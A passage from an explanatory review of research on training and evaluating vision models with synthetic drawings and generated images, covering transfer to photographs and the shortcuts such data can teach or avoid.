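The cosine similarity between the directions (1 for identical, 0 for perpendicular) averaged 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. It varied widely between concepts and generators. For "cloister", it was 0.89 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.39 with GPT-Image-1, while for "cast iron" it was below 0.32 with all three generators.

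These figures need a baseline, because photographs of the same concept also differ from one another. Astolfi and colleagues provide a partial one by comparing images' CLIP features. Photographs had an average similarity of 0.74 to other photographs of the same concept, and generated pictures had a similarity of 0.67 to 0.71 to photographs, so the gap between the image types is fairly small in these features. Generated pictures again varied less, with similarities of 0.86 to 0.91 to one another.

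Replacing the photographs with generated pictures also affected the explanations, moving a concept's importance score up or down by about 0.04 on average. For comparison, using GPT-Image-1 to remove the concept from photographs, such as the grass around a golf ball, lowered the score by 0.031 on average when the concept's direction came from photographs. The drop was 0.013 to 0.016 when the direction came from generated pictures, so those directions were less sensitive to whether the concept was present.

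Part of the difference may come from a shortcut in how the directions are made. The method compares examples of a concept with a set of other images, and the researchers used the same comparison set for photographed and generated examples. If that set consists of photographs, the direction made from generated examples of "striped" reflects the difference between generated images and photographs as well as the difference between stripes and other things. Removing the stripes from a photograph would not change the part that reflects how the images were made. Comparing generated examples with other generated images should cancel much of that part.

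These results do not contradict those of Savietto and colleagues. A direction can differ from its photographic counterpart and still change a model's answers, and Astolfi and colleagues did not try to change any answers. Colours are also simpler than concepts such as "cloister", and the drawings fixed the colour exactly, whereas the appearance of a generated cloister depends on the generator.

### Useful skills from synthetic images

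Synthetic images can teach skills that work on photographs, especially when researchers vary everything that should not affect the answer. In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models to identify an object's position in an image from nine options, such as "top left". Each training image showed a single drawn shape on a black background, and every colour and shape appeared equally often in every position. They then tested the models on the positions of objects in MS-COCO photographs.

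| Accuracy on photographs | Before fine-tuning | After about 1,300 drawings | After about 1,300 balanced photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30% | 43% | 67% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45% | 65% | 64% |
| Molmo | 37% | 58% | 45% |
| Qwen2-VL | 39% | 60% | 61% |
| CLIP | 22% | 22% | 36% |

Four of the five models improved by 13 to 21 points after training on drawings. The drawings helped two of them about as much as balanced photographs did, and helped Molmo more. Rizzoli and colleagues also report that all four did better with the drawings than with all 161,000 training photographs. That comparison is less informative, because LLaVA-NeXT scored 0% on the photographs after training on the full set. Guessing would give 11%, so something probably went wrong with the training or the answer format.

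The drawings were balanced but still allowed a shortcut. Each contained a single shape, so a model could ignore the name in the question and report the position of the only thing that was not black. CLIP reached 100% on new drawings but did not improve on photographs, which is consistent with this rule. The other models may have partly learned it, since they scored at least 96% on new drawings but no more than 65% on photographs. Rizzoli and colleagues could test this by comparing accuracy on photographs where the named object is the most prominent with accuracy on photographs where something else is more prominent.

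Generated images can also be good training material. *VisionFoundry* (2026) compares fine-tuning on photographs with fine-tuning on images generated from their captions, using the same questions and answers for both. Fine-tuning on the generated images gave scores 0.3 to 2.6 points higher on the five benchmarks reported. The questions came from the captions, and a generated image may show what the caption mentions more clearly than the original photograph does.

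#### Drawings that separate colour from shape

Synthetic images can also help a model avoid a shortcut that is present in photographs. In 2022, Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues trained networks on photographs in which each type of fruit had only one colour, then tested them on all combinations of type and colour (*Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors*). They used software to recolour the fruit. A second dataset contained photographs of clothing with the same kind of link between type and colour. An answer was correct only if it named both the type and the colour.

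The researchers trained some networks on an additional synthetic set in which shape, colour, texture, brightness and background varied independently. These networks had a separate internal vector for each property. The researchers specified that the type of fruit or clothing should depend on the shape vector, and the colour label on the colour vector.

| Training | Fruit, familiar combinations | Fruit, new combinations | Clothing, familiar combinations | Clothing, new combinations |
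|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only, separate vectors | 100% | 2.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% |
| With synthetic set, one shared vector | 100% | 1.1% | 85.5% | 0.2% |
| With synthetic set, separate vectors | 99.7% | 27.3% | 76.4% | 8.3% |
| The same, but only synthetic images shape the vectors | 95.5% | 40.7% | 32.7% | 17.0% |

The table compares photographs that agree with the link between type and colour (the familiar combinations) with photographs that conflict with it. The network in the first row relied almost entirely on the shortcut. The synthetic set helped only when the network also had separate vectors, and it helped most when the biased photographs could not influence those vectors at all.

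On clothing, the accuracy gap between familiar and new combinations shrank from 91 to 16 points, but mainly because accuracy on familiar combinations fell sharply. The network was less biased but still not good at the task. Saranrittichai and colleagues attribute the drop to the large difference between the synthetic images and the clothing photographs. On fruit, where the drop was small, the gap was still 55 points.

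The method also relies on the researchers' knowledge that colour should not determine the type of fruit. In a variant where each type appeared in at least two colours, the network learned on its own which vector to use. In some runs it linked the type of fruit to texture instead of shape. Texture does predict the type of fruit, so the network avoided the colour shortcut but may have adopted a texture shortcut.

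#### Coloured shapes as practice for image generators

*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, September 2026) uses coloured shapes to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A program writes a prompt for, say, three red circles to the left of two blue squares. The generator makes a picture, and a second program finds the coloured regions, classifies their outlines and checks each requirement. It gives partial credit, so the score for "left of" rises as the shapes approach the required distance. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring pictures more likely.

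| | Before training | After training on coloured shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured-shape prompts, all requirements met | 2.8% | 28.3% |
| GenEval, prompts about everyday objects | 0.616 | 0.729 |
| Accuracy of written text in pictures | 0.476 | 0.587 |
| Automatic rating of visual appeal | 5.517 | 5.483 |

The gains on everyday objects were largest for position and counting, the skills the model had practised directly on coloured shapes. On 160 natural prompts, people preferred the shape-trained model's pictures to the original model's in 72% of comparisons. The shape-trained model also scored higher on GenEval than a model trained with prompts about real objects, which scored 0.688. These results are for generating images from natural prompts, so they do not show how well a model recognises photographs.

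Some of the drawings' style carried over along with the skill. For one natural prompt, the trained generator drew a vase as a flat shape without shading. The checking program had never rewarded shading, since it checked only colours, outlines and positions. One vase is weak evidence, and on automatic measures of visual quality and preference, the generator scored slightly lower on two and higher on several others. When Li and colleagues added training prompts about real objects, the shading came back.

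### Why an improved skill can hide a shortcut

A model can learn a useful skill and a shortcut from the same images. Suppose a model recognises cubes in 60% of photographs, whatever the cubes' colour. After training on renderings in which most cubes are red, it recognises shapes better but also relies partly on colour.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs where colour agrees with the label | 60% | 95% |
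| Photographs where colour conflicts | 60% | 65% |
| Average if 90% of photographs agree | 60% | 92% |
| Average if half of the photographs agree | 60% | 80% |

The model improved in both groups, so a real skill may have carried over. But there is a new 30-point gap between the groups, so the shortcut carried over too. Both averages rose, and neither shows the gap. The model appears better when the test photographs more closely repeat the link in the training set.

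The successful experiments with drawn images are especially weak evidence about biased training sets. In Rizzoli and colleagues' training drawings, neither colour nor shape predicted the position the model had to name. Saranrittichai and colleagues varied the properties in their synthetic set independently of one another. The models therefore did not learn from either set to infer the answer from an irrelevant property such as colour, so the results cannot show whether such a shortcut would have carried over to photographs.
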